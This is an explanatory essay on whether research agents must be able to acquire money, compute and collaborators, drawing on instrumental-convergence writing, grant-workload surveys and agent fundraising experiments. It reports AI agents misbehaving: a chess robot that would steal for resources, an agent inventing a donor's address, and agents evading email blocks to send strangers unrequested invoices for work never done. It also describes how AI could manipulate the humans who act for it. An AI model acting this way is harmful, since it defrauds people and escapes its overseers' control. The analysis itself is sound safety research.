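# Whether useful research and engineering agents must secure funding, compute and collaborators

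## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or operating instruments. Companies and laboratories are giving agents a growing share of their research and engineering work. This work requires money, equipment and other people's help. One argument in AI safety is that an agent able to carry out a project from start to finish must already be good at obtaining these things. If the argument is sound, developers cannot build such an agent without this skill. Safety researchers care because the agent could use the same skill to pursue goals that nobody gave it.

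Suppose a chemist suspects that lithium-ion cells would charge faster in the cold with a different mix of solvents in the electrolyte, the liquid that carries ions between a cell's electrodes. To test this, someone first has to find money for perhaps a year of work. The project needs very pure solvents and lithium salts, a sealed box of dry argon to handle them in, and channels on a battery cycler, a machine that charges and discharges test cells for weeks. Simulations to narrow down the candidate mixtures take *compute*, meaning computing power, usually time on specialised chips. The solvents are flammable, so a safety office has to approve the protocol. Cell performance depends heavily on a thin film that forms on the electrode. Few people can image this film well, and the chemist would like one of them as a collaborator. More needs arise during the work. For example, if the cells start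 losing capacity after eighty cycles, the team will want microscope time that it hasn't booked.

*Resource acquisition* means getting control or use of money, compute, equipment, data, permissions or people's effort that one did not start with. It includes *procurement*, the process of buying for a project, from specifying a need to paying for and checking the delivery. In a university, much of the rest falls to the *principal investigator*, the scientist who leads the project and answers to its funder.

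### The six steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. Valuable projects need inputs that the agent does not start with.
2. Other parties hold those inputs, and someone must pay them, persuade them or bargain with them.
3. An agent that runs the project end to end does this itself.
4. So the agent has *acquisition skill*: the ability to acquire resources when it tries, whatever its motives.
5. That skill carries over to ends other than the project.
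6. So a useful agent without general acquisition skill is not available.

The first two steps are empirical, and they hold more firmly for some projects than for others. A proof in pure mathematics may need little beyond compute and a library. The electrolyte project needs a dozen things from half a dozen parties. A chemical supplier sells solvent at a list price to any approved customer, so buying it takes an account and a payment card, whereas the microscopist has to be persuaded. The more of a project's inputs depend on persuading someone, the more skill the project demands.

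Step 3 is conceptual. An *end-to-end project* is one in which one party does everything from choosing the question to delivering the result, including obtaining what the work needs. An agent running such a project therefore acquires resources itself by definition, but the definition leaves open whether a useful agent has to work that way. *Human-held acquisition* is any arrangement in which humans obtain the resources and the agent does the remaining work. The cells still need a cycler, but a person negotiates for it. Step 3 does not hold under such an arrangement, so the argument stops before it reaches any claim about skills. The simplest version is a *granted budget*, a fixed amount of money or compute that humans give an agent and that the agent cannot increase itself.

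Step 4 also looks conceptual, since an agent that keeps succeeding at something is evidently able to do it. But the success may not be due to the agent's own ability. A request for microscope time sent under a famous professor's name may succeed because of the name, and the same agent might get nowhere without it. Whether the skill then carries over, as step 5 claims, is an empirical question, and the most open one. An agent that can write a fundable battery proposal may or may not be good at raising money for something else. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that an agent would not be useful enough to count if it left humans to acquire the resources. That premise is a claim about cost and competition, so definitions can't settle it.

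### Skill, tendency and consent

Even if all six steps hold, they establish only an ability to acquire resources, not an *acquisition tendency*, which is a disposition to acquire resources unasked or beyond what the task needs. A skilled agent without this tendency would write an excellent grant application, but only when told to. An agent with the tendency but little skill would repeatedly request computing time it did not need, and be refused. To conclude that an agent would have the tendency, one needs a further premise about what training rewards or what agents with goals have reason to do.

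The best-known premise of this sort is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, including resources. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis and worded it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Others have since tried to prove versions of the thesis, and Gallow uses decision theory to question it in *Instrumental Divergence*.

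The six-step argument starts from a job and works out what doing it requires, so it doesn't need to assume that the agent has goals of its own. An agent with no interest in money, for example, still has to pay for the solvent. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, starts instead from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish some goal, and asks what such a system would want.

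The two lines of reasoning can lead to different conclusions in practice. Bostrom allowed that agents without an easy way of acquiring resources may often gain too little from pursuing more to justify the effort, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. An agent competing for every instrument hour in a crowded laboratory would be in roughly that position. It would have little reason to accumulate resources, but it would still need the cycler to test its electrolyte cells. If the agent instead had a budget that covered everything, its job would no longer require it to acquire anything, but it would still have a motive to do so under the convergence argument. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources to check its count again and again, so long as doing so had no relevant downside.

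How an agent acquires resources matters as well as whether it does. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) describes a chess robot that values only winning games against good players. More compute would help it, as would money for chess books and tutors, and nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. The post lists the ways of getting what others hold as "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Trade appears alongside theft and murder because the imagined robot chooses its methods by results alone. In a November 2007 talk, Omohundro suggested that designers could change this by building respect for property into the system, or that a society could do so by punishing bad behaviour reliably enough.

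The electrolyte project calls only for trade and honest persuasion. This is acquiring by consent, because the funder, the supplier and the microscopist each know what they are being asked for and agree to it. Running the simulations on another group's account would be taking without permission. Manipulation also counts as taking, even when the person manipulated formally agrees, as a funder does by signing an award letter after an applicant has misled them about pilot data. The first four steps of the argument support at most the need for skill at acquiring by consent. Some of that skill, such as a sense of what a grant reviewer hopes to read, would serve a dishonest agent equally well. But breaking into a computing cluster takes different know-how from applying for time on it.

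### The idea in the alignment literature

Writers on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, came to the job-centred version of the argument partly by asking which tasks a safe system could perform. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022), a widely read statement of this version on the forum LessWrong, paraphrases a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. Its example is a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth argues that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources and also involve consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their outcomes. Because this claim is about plans, it would apply equally to an "oracle", a system that only prints plans for humans to carry out. Wentworth adds that most of the plans would acquire resources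 in ways unfriendly to human values, because those values are complex and a search for effective plans will not respect them by default.

The claim about resources is easy to accept for cancer, where a clinical trial needs patients, drugs and a sponsor. The claim about unfriendliness is much weaker, because it rests on an intuition about a list of plans that nobody can write out, and the proportion of bad plans on that list depends on how one counts plans.

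Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied by swapping in other tasks: beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and so on up to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it clearly fails for chess, because people have built chess programs that win without acquiring anything. Whether it holds must therefore depend on some feature of the task. A commenter called DaemonicSigil proposed two features: how hard the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Solving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a company is hard and entangled with the real world. Ngo thought this reasonable but asked why the argument should start to hold at one particular level of difficulty and entanglement rather than at half or twice that level. People replied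 with intuitions but gave no measurements.

Whether an agent must acquire resources seems to depend more on how isolated the problem is than on how difficult it is. A problem like the Riemann hypothesis mostly requires compute and existing mathematics, which a laboratory can provide at the start. Testing an electrolyte is intellectually far easier, but it involves a supplier, a safety office and a microscopist.

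The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a general system with the task of being best at chess would sooner or later seek resources, much as a person with that task would buy a strong chess program instead of learning the game. But in the same thread, in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Mowshowitz conceded that a system with a large enough endowment relative to the problem can just solve it, although this mostly does not happen for "anything really worth doing". A granted budget is an attempt to supply such an endowment. Ngo answered that highly agentic systems would misbehave on almost any task, so their behaviour shows little about the first AI able to do a given one. Ngo hoped that early systems capable of groundbreaking science would be comparatively bad at the skills needed to take over the world. If so, step 5 would fail or hold only weakly.

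Nate Soares, who also works on alignment, argued in the discussion that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan beforehand. This makes endowments harder to arrange. Someone planning a series of biology experiments would have to specify a follow-up for every possible result, then a follow-up to each of those, and the plan would soon become unmanageable. Whoever runs the work has to keep making decisions as the results come in. The electrolyte team, for example, needed microscope time it had not booked. Humans can control the money for such a project, but they cannot buy everything on the first day and then leave.

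Later that year, *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (tailcalled, 2022) put forward a bolder version of step 5. It argues that an intelligence can be general only because some means serve many ends. The commenter leogao agreed and concluded that attempts to make AI safe by avoiding instrumental convergence would probably fail, because they would remove what makes the system useful. The general point is plausible, but it does not show that the particular means used in a battery project, such as filling in a safety form or trying to recruit a microscopist, are among those that serve many ends.

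Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, was more guarded and separated two abilities that hard tasks might require. Agentic planning is making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, using models of the world. A system that only writes a business plan on request does not qualify. A planner has strategic awareness if its models represent the effects of gaining and keeping power reasonably well, so that it could say about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power. The 2022 version of the paper argued that both abilities help with many tasks people care about, including running scientific experiments, which involves sub-tasks such as dealing with stakeholders and managing resource allocation. This falls short of step 4, because an agent may know exactly what a thousand more chip-hours would do for its simulations without knowing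 how to persuade an allocation committee to grant them.

Carlsmith also distrusted the common inference that if humans use some capability to do a task, an AI system will need that capability to do it too, and called the track record of such claims "quite poor". For example, the self-driving cars of the time had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. The same caution applies to step 4. Human scientists get their instrument time through charm and reputation, but an agent might not have to.

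The report also describes how a job can be divided among several systems. To automate a chief executive's long-term planning, a company might use one system to propose plans, another to predict earnings, a third to predict whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth to break it into sub-tasks. People could do some of these tasks, although Carlsmith expected pressure towards fuller automation because slow humans would delay the rest. The human's work must also constrain what the whole system does; otherwise, Carlsmith noted, it may make no difference whether a human or a machine performs it. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* puts this more starkly, describing people who do physical work for an AI system as its actuators, whom it can manipulate into doing things they would not want on reflection. In the electrolyte project, a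 purchasing officer who orders whatever the agent lists would control acquisition in name only. To have real control, the officer must be free to refuse an order and know enough about the work to tell when to do so.

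## How much of a research project consists of obtaining resources

Step 1 of the argument is that valuable projects need inputs that the agent does not start with. The best evidence comes from surveys, conducted since 2005, of how much time human researchers spend raising money and doing the paperwork that comes with it. Time is an imperfect measure, because a project can depend completely on a permit that took an afternoon to get, but it does show how much work is involved.

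### Time spent on raising money

The largest surveys come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, through which US universities and federal agencies try to cut the paperwork on research grants. In early 2012 it surveyed principal investigators with federal grants, and 13,453 replied, about a quarter of those asked. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reports that, by their own estimates, these investigators spent 42.3% of the research time on their federal projects on tasks other than research: 15.4% on writing proposals, 5.7% on administration before the award, 13.6% on administration after it, and 7.6% on writing reports.

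Only the proposals and the pre-award work strictly count as acquiring resources, and together they make up 21.1%, half of the total. Reports account for money that has already arrived, as does much of the administration after an award, such as certifying how many hours each person worked. But post-award administration also covers finances and personnel, and some of that must be buying and hiring. Researchers who work with people or animals also need an ethics committee's approval, which is a permission and therefore a resource. This took them far more time than any other administrative duty.

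Some of the time spent on proposals, however, is research. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 US academics, nearly all of them astronomers or psychologists who had recently applied for a grant, and told them to count background reading and data analysis as proposal time. Of the nonfinancial benefits listed in the questionnaire, respondents agreed most strongly that writing a proposal sharpened their scientific thinking. A chemist who works out on paper which solvent mixtures to test has done some of the electrolyte project even if the proposal isn't funded.

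A second survey, with a different sample and questions, found nearly the same share. In *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) asked 4,357 professors at about 150 US research universities how they expected to divide their working week over the next five years. The average week was 49 hours, with 37% for research and 9% for raising research money. That puts fundraising at about four and a half hours a week, or a fifth of the time for research and fundraising combined. Only 3% of the professors invited took part, and the sample includes the humanities, so the close match with the 2012 figure is partly luck. The standard deviation for fundraising was 11 percentage points, more than the average, so many professors spend almost no time on it and some spend a large part of their week.

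Myers and colleagues also asked the professors about their funding, which bears more directly on step 1 than any count of hours. On average, the professors had about $399,000 of guaranteed research funding for the next five years and expected to raise another $511,000, so more than half of their expected funding was not yet guaranteed.

Myers and colleagues also found that professors who spend more time on teaching, administration or clinical work tend to do less research, but those who spend more time on fundraising do not. Professors who raise more money also consider their own research riskier. The researchers suggest that these professors may depend on grants for their salaries, or that ambitious projects may need more resources. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but if the second is, step 1 holds best for the projects people would most like agents to run.

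How a country pays for research also affects the share. Bournemouth University's *Swedes spend tenth of research time applying for funding* (2011) reports on a Swedish government analysis of data from 2009, when external funds made up only about half of the research money at Swedish universities. Researchers there spent 10% of their research time applying for funding. The Swedish and American surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is loose. But chemists need the same materials in both countries, so some of the American fifth probably reflects who holds the money and how they distribute it, which could change even if experiments required the same resources.

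Newer figures are less detailed. *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) reports that the total share of research time lost to grant requirements was 42.3% in both of the partnership's earlier surveys and 44.3% in 2018, about 12 hours a week. Most of the explanations Masucci gives for the growing burden involve new regulations and policies that differ between agencies, which suggests more compliance work but not necessarily more fundraising. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, still relied on the partnership's numbers in 2025. *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* (Licitra) gives their estimate for a typical researcher as "more than 40 percent".

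All of these surveys predate some large changes in funding. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* reports that in 2025 the two main US funders of academic science, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants and made roughly a quarter fewer new awards than in the preceding decade. An investigator who loses a grant halfway through has to find the money again. Competition has also grown. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that 12 funders around the world received on average 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022. Unless the funders' budgets grew as fast, applicants now have to write more proposals for each grant they win.

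### What it takes to win one grant

Averages over a working year don't show how much work goes into each successful proposal. In von Hippel and von Hippel's survey, astronomers and psychologists reported that their latest proposal took the lead investigator 116 hours and the other investigators a combined 55 hours. Over three years, they each submitted about four proposals and won about one grant. If their other proposals took as long, each grant required about 650 hours of work.

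Medical researchers in Australia spent even more time on proposals. In March 2012 the National Health and Medical Research Council received 3,727 proposals for project grants, and it funded 21% of those it reviewed. Preparing a proposal took an average of 34 working days of researchers' time, with 38 for a new proposal and 28 for a resubmission. At that success rate, researchers spent about 162 working days writing proposals for each grant funded, mostly on proposals that failed. They spent around 550 working years on the whole round.

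Von Hippel and von Hippel found no relation between the time an investigator spent on a proposal and whether it was funded. In Australia, ten extra days of the lead researcher's time were associated with slightly lower odds of success, though the data were also consistent with no effect. These results don't show that skill is irrelevant, since an experienced writer may need less time to produce a better proposal. But much of the effort seems to come from competition for limited funding, and funders would still hand out the same amount if every applicant spent half as long writing.

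Hours are therefore a poor guide to what an agent would face. An agent might take minutes to draft a proposal that takes a chemist three weeks, and the fifth of research time in the American surveys would shrink to very little. But the electrolyte project would need just as much money, and a funder would still have to agree to provide it.

Applicants also cannot be sure of winning funding. If a funder accepts a share *p* of proposals and each decision is independent, an applicant's chance of winning nothing in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 20% success rate and one proposal a year, 51% of applicants would have nothing after three years. Von Hippel and von Hippel tested the independence assumption on 50 of their respondents and found that it did not hold. In this small sample, 17 of the 35 who had won a grant in the previous three years won again in 2012, compared with 1 of the 15 who had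 not.

This pattern could arise because the successful applicants are better researchers, because they write better proposals, or because funders trust names they know. Reviewers' ratings do little to show which explanation is right, because reviewers agree so little. One large study that von Hippel and von Hippel cite put the reliability of the ratings between 0.15 and 0.2, where 1 would mean full agreement. A new agent would start among the applicants without a record, however good its proposal was.

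### Acquisition in lists of research tasks

Job descriptions offer a check on the surveys, because they list what a researcher does besides dealing with funders. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used one in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations and rates how important each task is. Following safety procedures with toxic materials scores highest, at 92, while writing grant applications scores 75, the same as publishing in journals.

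Applying for grants is the only one of the 14 tasks that consists of obtaining a resource. No entry covers ordering reagents or hiring a technician. Medical scientists need both, so this work is probably either minor for them or done by other people. Hospitals have purchasing and personnel staff, whose jobs O\*NET describes separately.

Erdil and Barnett also marked which tasks they thought a system could do by abstract reasoning alone, meaning purely linguistic, logical or mathematical work. They picked six, including grant writing. The tasks they expected to resist automation were mostly lab work, such as preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. On this view, grant writing, the most visible way scientists obtain resources, is among the easier parts of their job to automate. Erdil and Barnett acknowledged that these were guesses, and they considered only writing an application,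 which is just part of getting funded.

Their wider claim supports the argument better. They wrote that AI systems would probably need to operate ordinary computer software on their own, coordinate with human teams, keep complicated projects on course for a long time and handle physical equipment to automate research completely. Coordination would include much of the acquisition that O\*NET leaves out. For example, someone who needs a colleague's microscope has to fit in with that colleague's plans, which nobody lists as a separate task.

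Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, proposes a much more detailed list for AI research, so that forecasters can track which parts of the job AI has taken over. It breaks the work of a leading AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

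None of the six categories is specifically for securing chips, money or staff. The hardware work under "Run" starts once the company has large clusters of chips, and consists of keeping them healthy, busy and quick to recover from faults. Asking for a larger share of the clusters could still fall under "Decide", so the categories do not show that AI researchers never compete for compute. Denain, Kwon and Ho drew up the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and invited readers to point out what they had missed. But the list clearly emphasizes using resources over obtaining them, which fits how such companies work. Executives and finance departments raise the capital and sign the contracts for chips, and researchers start with an allocation.

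Research at an AI company needs enormous resources, but each researcher does comparatively little to obtain them. An agent that took over a researcher's job would also get the resources allocated to that researcher. In a university, the same person often runs the experiments and raises the money, so research and fundraising look like a single job.

### When testing costs more than thinking

These lists describe jobs as people do them now, when having ideas takes up a good part of a scientist's time. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider what happens as AI makes ideas almost effortless to produce. This doesn't make the ideas easier to test. Materials scientists can already predict millions of new crystal structures by computer, for instance, but someone has to make a crystal to check the prediction.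 Without more laboratories, they argue, producing hypotheses more easily would only move the backlog to laboratory testing.

The cost of a test varies enormously between fields. Sequencing a human genome has become several orders of magnitude cheaper, while the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a drug to approval in the US has roughly doubled every nine years. One estimate puts that cost at $2.6 billion. After an agent proposes a promising molecule, developing and testing it can take a decade. In particle physics, testing a theory may require time on one of a handful of machines in the world.

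Tomašev and colleagues conclude that an autonomous AI scientist must be able to weigh costs. When a chemist uses AI as a tool, the chemist judges whether an experiment is worth its cost. An agent working alone has to make that judgement itself and revise it as results come in, or it will propose theoretically sound work that cannot be carried out. It would also have to negotiate. Tomašev and colleagues envisage markets in which agents and human researchers trade laboratory time, data and analysis. For example, an agent testing a hypothesis on confidential patient records would agree on a precisely defined task with the hospital, whose own agent or staff would then run the analysis in-house.

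The case that useful agents must be able to weigh costs is much stronger than the case that they must be able to negotiate. An agent with a granted budget for the electrolyte project would have to decide whether a third batch of cells was worth the money, but it could do this well without persuading anyone. It would need to negotiate only if it had to obtain resources from parties with other plans for them, and a laboratory could instead have a committee allocate microscope hours. Tomašev and colleagues prefer markets partly because they doubt that peer review, personal trust and other human arrangements can keep up with large numbers of agents. This is a reason to think that agents that negotiate might be more efficient, but it does not show that useful agents must negotiate.

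Some research depends on scarce inputs that no one can get faster. Testing a drought-resistant crop takes at least one growing season, and often several across different climates. A treatment for a chronic disease needs years of follow-up, and a clinical trial needs volunteers, whose number is limited however well the sponsor recruits. In projects like these, skill at obtaining resources removes only some of the delay.

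### Work that needs little beyond compute

Mathematics is the clearest exception to step 1. Even checking a result takes few resources, because the program Lean can verify a fully formalised proof. Masucci found that investigators in physics and mathematics faced lighter grant requirements than those in other fields. Tomašev and colleagues expect mathematics and theoretical computer science to speed up first, because agents in those fields can test an idea almost as easily as they can produce it.

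Even so, proofs can be expensive. AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Tomašev and colleagues point out that this took a large number of agents running on the most advanced models, and call the achievement "fairly capital-intensive". But the money went to one input, compute, which whoever runs the agents can supply before they begin. For step 1, the number of parties who hold what a project needs seems to matter more than the total cost.

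Much software development, like mathematics, doesn't require an agent to obtain more resources. An agent that writes a faster sorting routine can test it on the same machine. AI research also starts on compute that the company has already allocated, but it may soon need more. Erdil and Barnett argue that progress in AI needs experiments as well as ideas, and that extra thinking can replace experiments only up to a point.

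Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, increasing one input while the other stays fixed raises output only up to a ceiling. In the standard model, with σ constant, the ceiling is (1/*s*)^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting output, where *s* is the fixed input's initial share of the value produced. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If σ were also 0.7 for AI research, and experiments initially accounted for half of the value produced, unlimited thinking on a fixed stock of chips would raise output at most about fivefold, and further progress would require more chips.

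Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, and a value of 1 or more would remove the ceiling. They find it suggestive that the compute used in AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year. If they are right, an agent doing AI research could work for some time with the resources it was given, but somebody would eventually have to obtain more.

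Simulation can reduce the amount of lab work an experimental project needs. Chemists already use it to predict which battery electrolytes will be stable, and an agent could screen thousands of mixtures on a fixed compute budget before any lab work began. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations as a filter but warn against substituting them for experiments. Models simplify the real process, and agents are good at finding solutions that score well only because of a flaw in the model. Someone still has to test the cells on a cycler, and some of the compounds may be toxic or explosive, so the project would again involve the safety office.

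Step 1 therefore holds strongly for clinical trials, field studies and most laboratory science, but only weakly for proofs and for software that runs on ordinary machines. AI research falls in between, and the sooner the allocated compute runs short, the more strongly Step 1 applies.

A larger endowment at the start would move some laboratory projects towards the mathematical end, but good practice limits how far. Tomašev and colleagues advise against committing large sums before the evidence justifies them. They recommend that an idea pass a computer screen, then a small study, and only then a full-scale test. Funders have good reason to want the same. An electrolyte project run this way would begin with enough money for a few dozen cells, and whoever ran it would have to ask for more after each good result.

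## Raising money

An electrolyte project that gets good results from its first few dozen cells needs more money for the next stage. To get it from a research funder, the chemist has to find one, fit the project to its aims, establish credibility, write the proposal, answer objections, accept the funder's terms and later report back. Some of these steps are mostly writing, which AI agents do well. Others depend on reputation, legal standing or personal trust, and agents have so far had to rely on people for those.

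An agent looking for a funder can read hundreds of open calls in the time a chemist takes to read one. Fitting the project to a call is mostly writing, though it may also change the research. A transport agency will care how the cells perform in a car in winter, while a funder of grid storage will care more about how many years they last. Agents can also draft entire proposals. The system of agents described in *FundingClaw* (2026) does this in three stages, covering the rationale, the research content and the "research foundation", where applicants usually describe their earlier work and facilities. It also reviews and scores its own drafts. Its developers still plan to check those scores against human expert panels, so it is unclear how its proposals would fare in a real competition.

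Credibility is harder to produce, because an agent can describe a track record but can't honestly invent one. The Humboldt Foundation, a German funder of research fellowships, gives an applicant's career and earlier work as much weight as the research proposal, according to its policy *The use of generative AI* (2025). It also asks the scientists who will host applicants to explain how they came into contact with them. When reviewers send comments, an applicant can answer their objections in writing, but some funders want to meet the applicant. The European Research Council's panels, for example, interview everyone they shortlist before deciding the final ranking, according to a letter to researchers (ERC, 2026).

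Accepting a funder's terms means signing an agreement, holding the money and being liable if it goes missing. An agent has no legal standing to do any of this, so a university or company has to. Reporting back is mostly writing, but the funder needs a person or institution to answer for the report's contents.

### Two charity campaigns

Charity donors ask for much less than research funders do, so raising money for charity is an easier start for agents. In the AI Village, a project of AI Digest, agents with their own computers pursue a goal together while the public watches. Their first goal, in 2025, was to raise money for a charity of their choice. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that a team of four agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium in 30 days, working about two hours a day.

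One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did most of the useful work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent out a press release and took questions from the public. Another agent was building a reputation on Reddit so that it could post about the campaign, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up a donor's address for a thank-you email, and a person had to point out the mistake. People could talk to the agents in the shared chat throughout, which both helped and distracted the agents.

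In spring 2026, newer and much more capable models ran an anniversary campaign for Doctors Without Borders. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) puts the final total at $510, about a quarter of what the 2025 agents raised. The main donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (Claude Opus 46 Model, 2026), shows $505 raised toward a $5,000 goal. The campaign also counted gifts made through a second site (Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot), 2026), which probably explains the other $5.

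The conditions had changed along with the models. Tekofsky attributes the lower total mainly to people being less excited to follow the agents, since followers had been the main donors in 2025. Interest fell partly because humans could no longer join the chat and partly because AI agents had become less of a novelty. The agents also needed the organisers' approval before contacting people unsolicited. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, reported that the team had submitted several requests and was waiting for answers. According to the log in AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, approvals came slowly, and a bug wiped out one day's requests.

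The agents aimed most of their promotion at sites for other agents, where they could post freely. On one small blogging platform, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. For weeks the team believed it had beaten the previous year's total, because it had mistaken a partial figure of $232 for that total.

These differences make it impossible to tell from the two totals which models were better at fundraising, and Tekofsky draws no such conclusion. A fair comparison would run old and new models at the same time, under the same rules and with audiences equally new to the idea. Many donors in 2025 may also have given because AI agents were asking, so that year's total doesn't measure skill alone. The messages on the 2026 page suggest this, since most congratulate the agents, and one donor wrote, "Anything that thinks is my brother." A chemist's agent could not count on such goodwill,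 especially once agents asking for money become common.

The agents in both campaigns also never had to sign for the money or account for how it was spent, because donors gave to established charities through established websites.

### Agents running businesses

A project can also pay for itself by selling something. Bottleneck Labs, which experiments with autonomous agents, gave OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol $350, a computer, an email account and a simple iPhone app with 61 users, and told it to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours the app had five more users and no new revenue, according to Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*.

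The agent handled the app's code well but could hardly reach any customers. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta. To raise the number of users, it then set up a $99.50 campaign with 50 paid testers and gave the testers an incentive to buy the app. It also sent many emails to people who had tried an earlier version. Its most successful approach was an honest request to the founder of a patient support group for permission to mention the app on the group's forum. When a bot check blocked the agent from posting, the founder agreed to post the message.

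The company then repeated the test with seven models, giving each $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their sites. Their only income was $5 that one agent paid itself. The test used about $360 of the starting money, and running the models cost about $2,800 more. Most agents chose to sleep for more than half the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

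Two of the agents sent bills to strangers. Qwen 3.8, a model from Alibaba, set up a service for checking public software code and sent free reports to the code's owners. When its email providers blocked further messages, it switched to invoices from the payment company Stripe, because Stripe emails each invoice itself. It billed people $12,350 for detailed audits that they had not ordered and it had not carried out. Grok 4.5 advertised a CV-rewriting service to job seekers whose addresses it had collected from an online hiring thread, and one of them complained publicly about getting about three emails a day. After reaching its email limit, Grok sent $81 in unsolicited invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided every invoice.

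An unrequested invoice brings in money only if the recipient pays by mistake or feels obliged to. Sending one therefore counts as taking money rather than acquiring it by consent, even though no one forces the recipient to pay. In its reasoning, Qwen 3.8 considered whether the invoices were too aggressive, then called them "a legitimate sales action". The instruction to make as much money as possible no doubt encouraged this, so the test shows which methods the models used under that pressure, not how they would behave on a battery project.

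The tests are also weak evidence of how agents compare with people. No human entrepreneur took them, and few would earn much in three days from an unknown new business. Faulty equipment caused some failures, such as when the first agent could not retrieve its bank card's security code. The models date from mid-2026, so later ones might do better. But the agents mainly needed customers who had some reason to trust them. Writing better sales emails would not have solved that problem, since the agents were already sending more emails than their providers would deliver or recipients wanted to read.

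### A fundraising avatar at universities

Many graduates already have this trust in their universities. In 2024 the company Givzey began supplying universities with an AI fundraiser, an avatar that sends donors videos, texts and emails and responds to their replies. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025), Givzey reported raising $2 million across 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025, an average of $40,000 each.

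At William & Mary, a university in Virginia, and the Illinois Institute of Technology, staff decide which donors the avatars contact and can redirect them, but the avatars choose what to send. Donors know that William & Mary's avatar, Wren, is an AI. When the university reached the highest official rank for research, Wren began telling donors about it and answered their questions about what the rank meant. Only 0.1% of donors opted out, according to Givzey.

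It is unclear how much of the $2 million was due to the AI, because the universities supplied their reputations, their donors' names and approved material for it to draw on. Results also varied with which donors staff assigned to the avatar. Bucknell University gave it excellent prospects and raised over $250,000, about an eighth of the total for all 50 institutions. William & Mary mostly assigned Wren people who had never donated or seemed unlikely to give much. Matthew Lambert, who runs its fundraising, thought better prospects would have brought in more.

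The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports no comparison group. Some graduates would have given anyway, so the avatar's contribution could be anything from a small part of the $2 million to most of it. A university could measure that contribution by randomly assigning similar donors to the avatar, its usual letters or no contact, then comparing how much each group gives.

The avatar probably helped, because the universities weren't reaching many of their donors. William & Mary had more than 30,000 donors in a year, but its staff had time for meaningful contact with only about 10,000, and it couldn't fill 40 fundraising jobs. A donor who hears from nobody may give more after a few friendly messages, even if the messages are no better than a human fundraiser's. But Wren is meant to hand donors over to human gift officers, so people still do much of the work that depends on personal trust.

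### AI-assisted grant applications

Research grants are closer to what an electrolyte project needs, and two studies have looked for signs of AI use in them. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) analysed the abstracts of 221,425 grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. The sample includes only successful applications, so it can't show whether AI improved anyone's chances.

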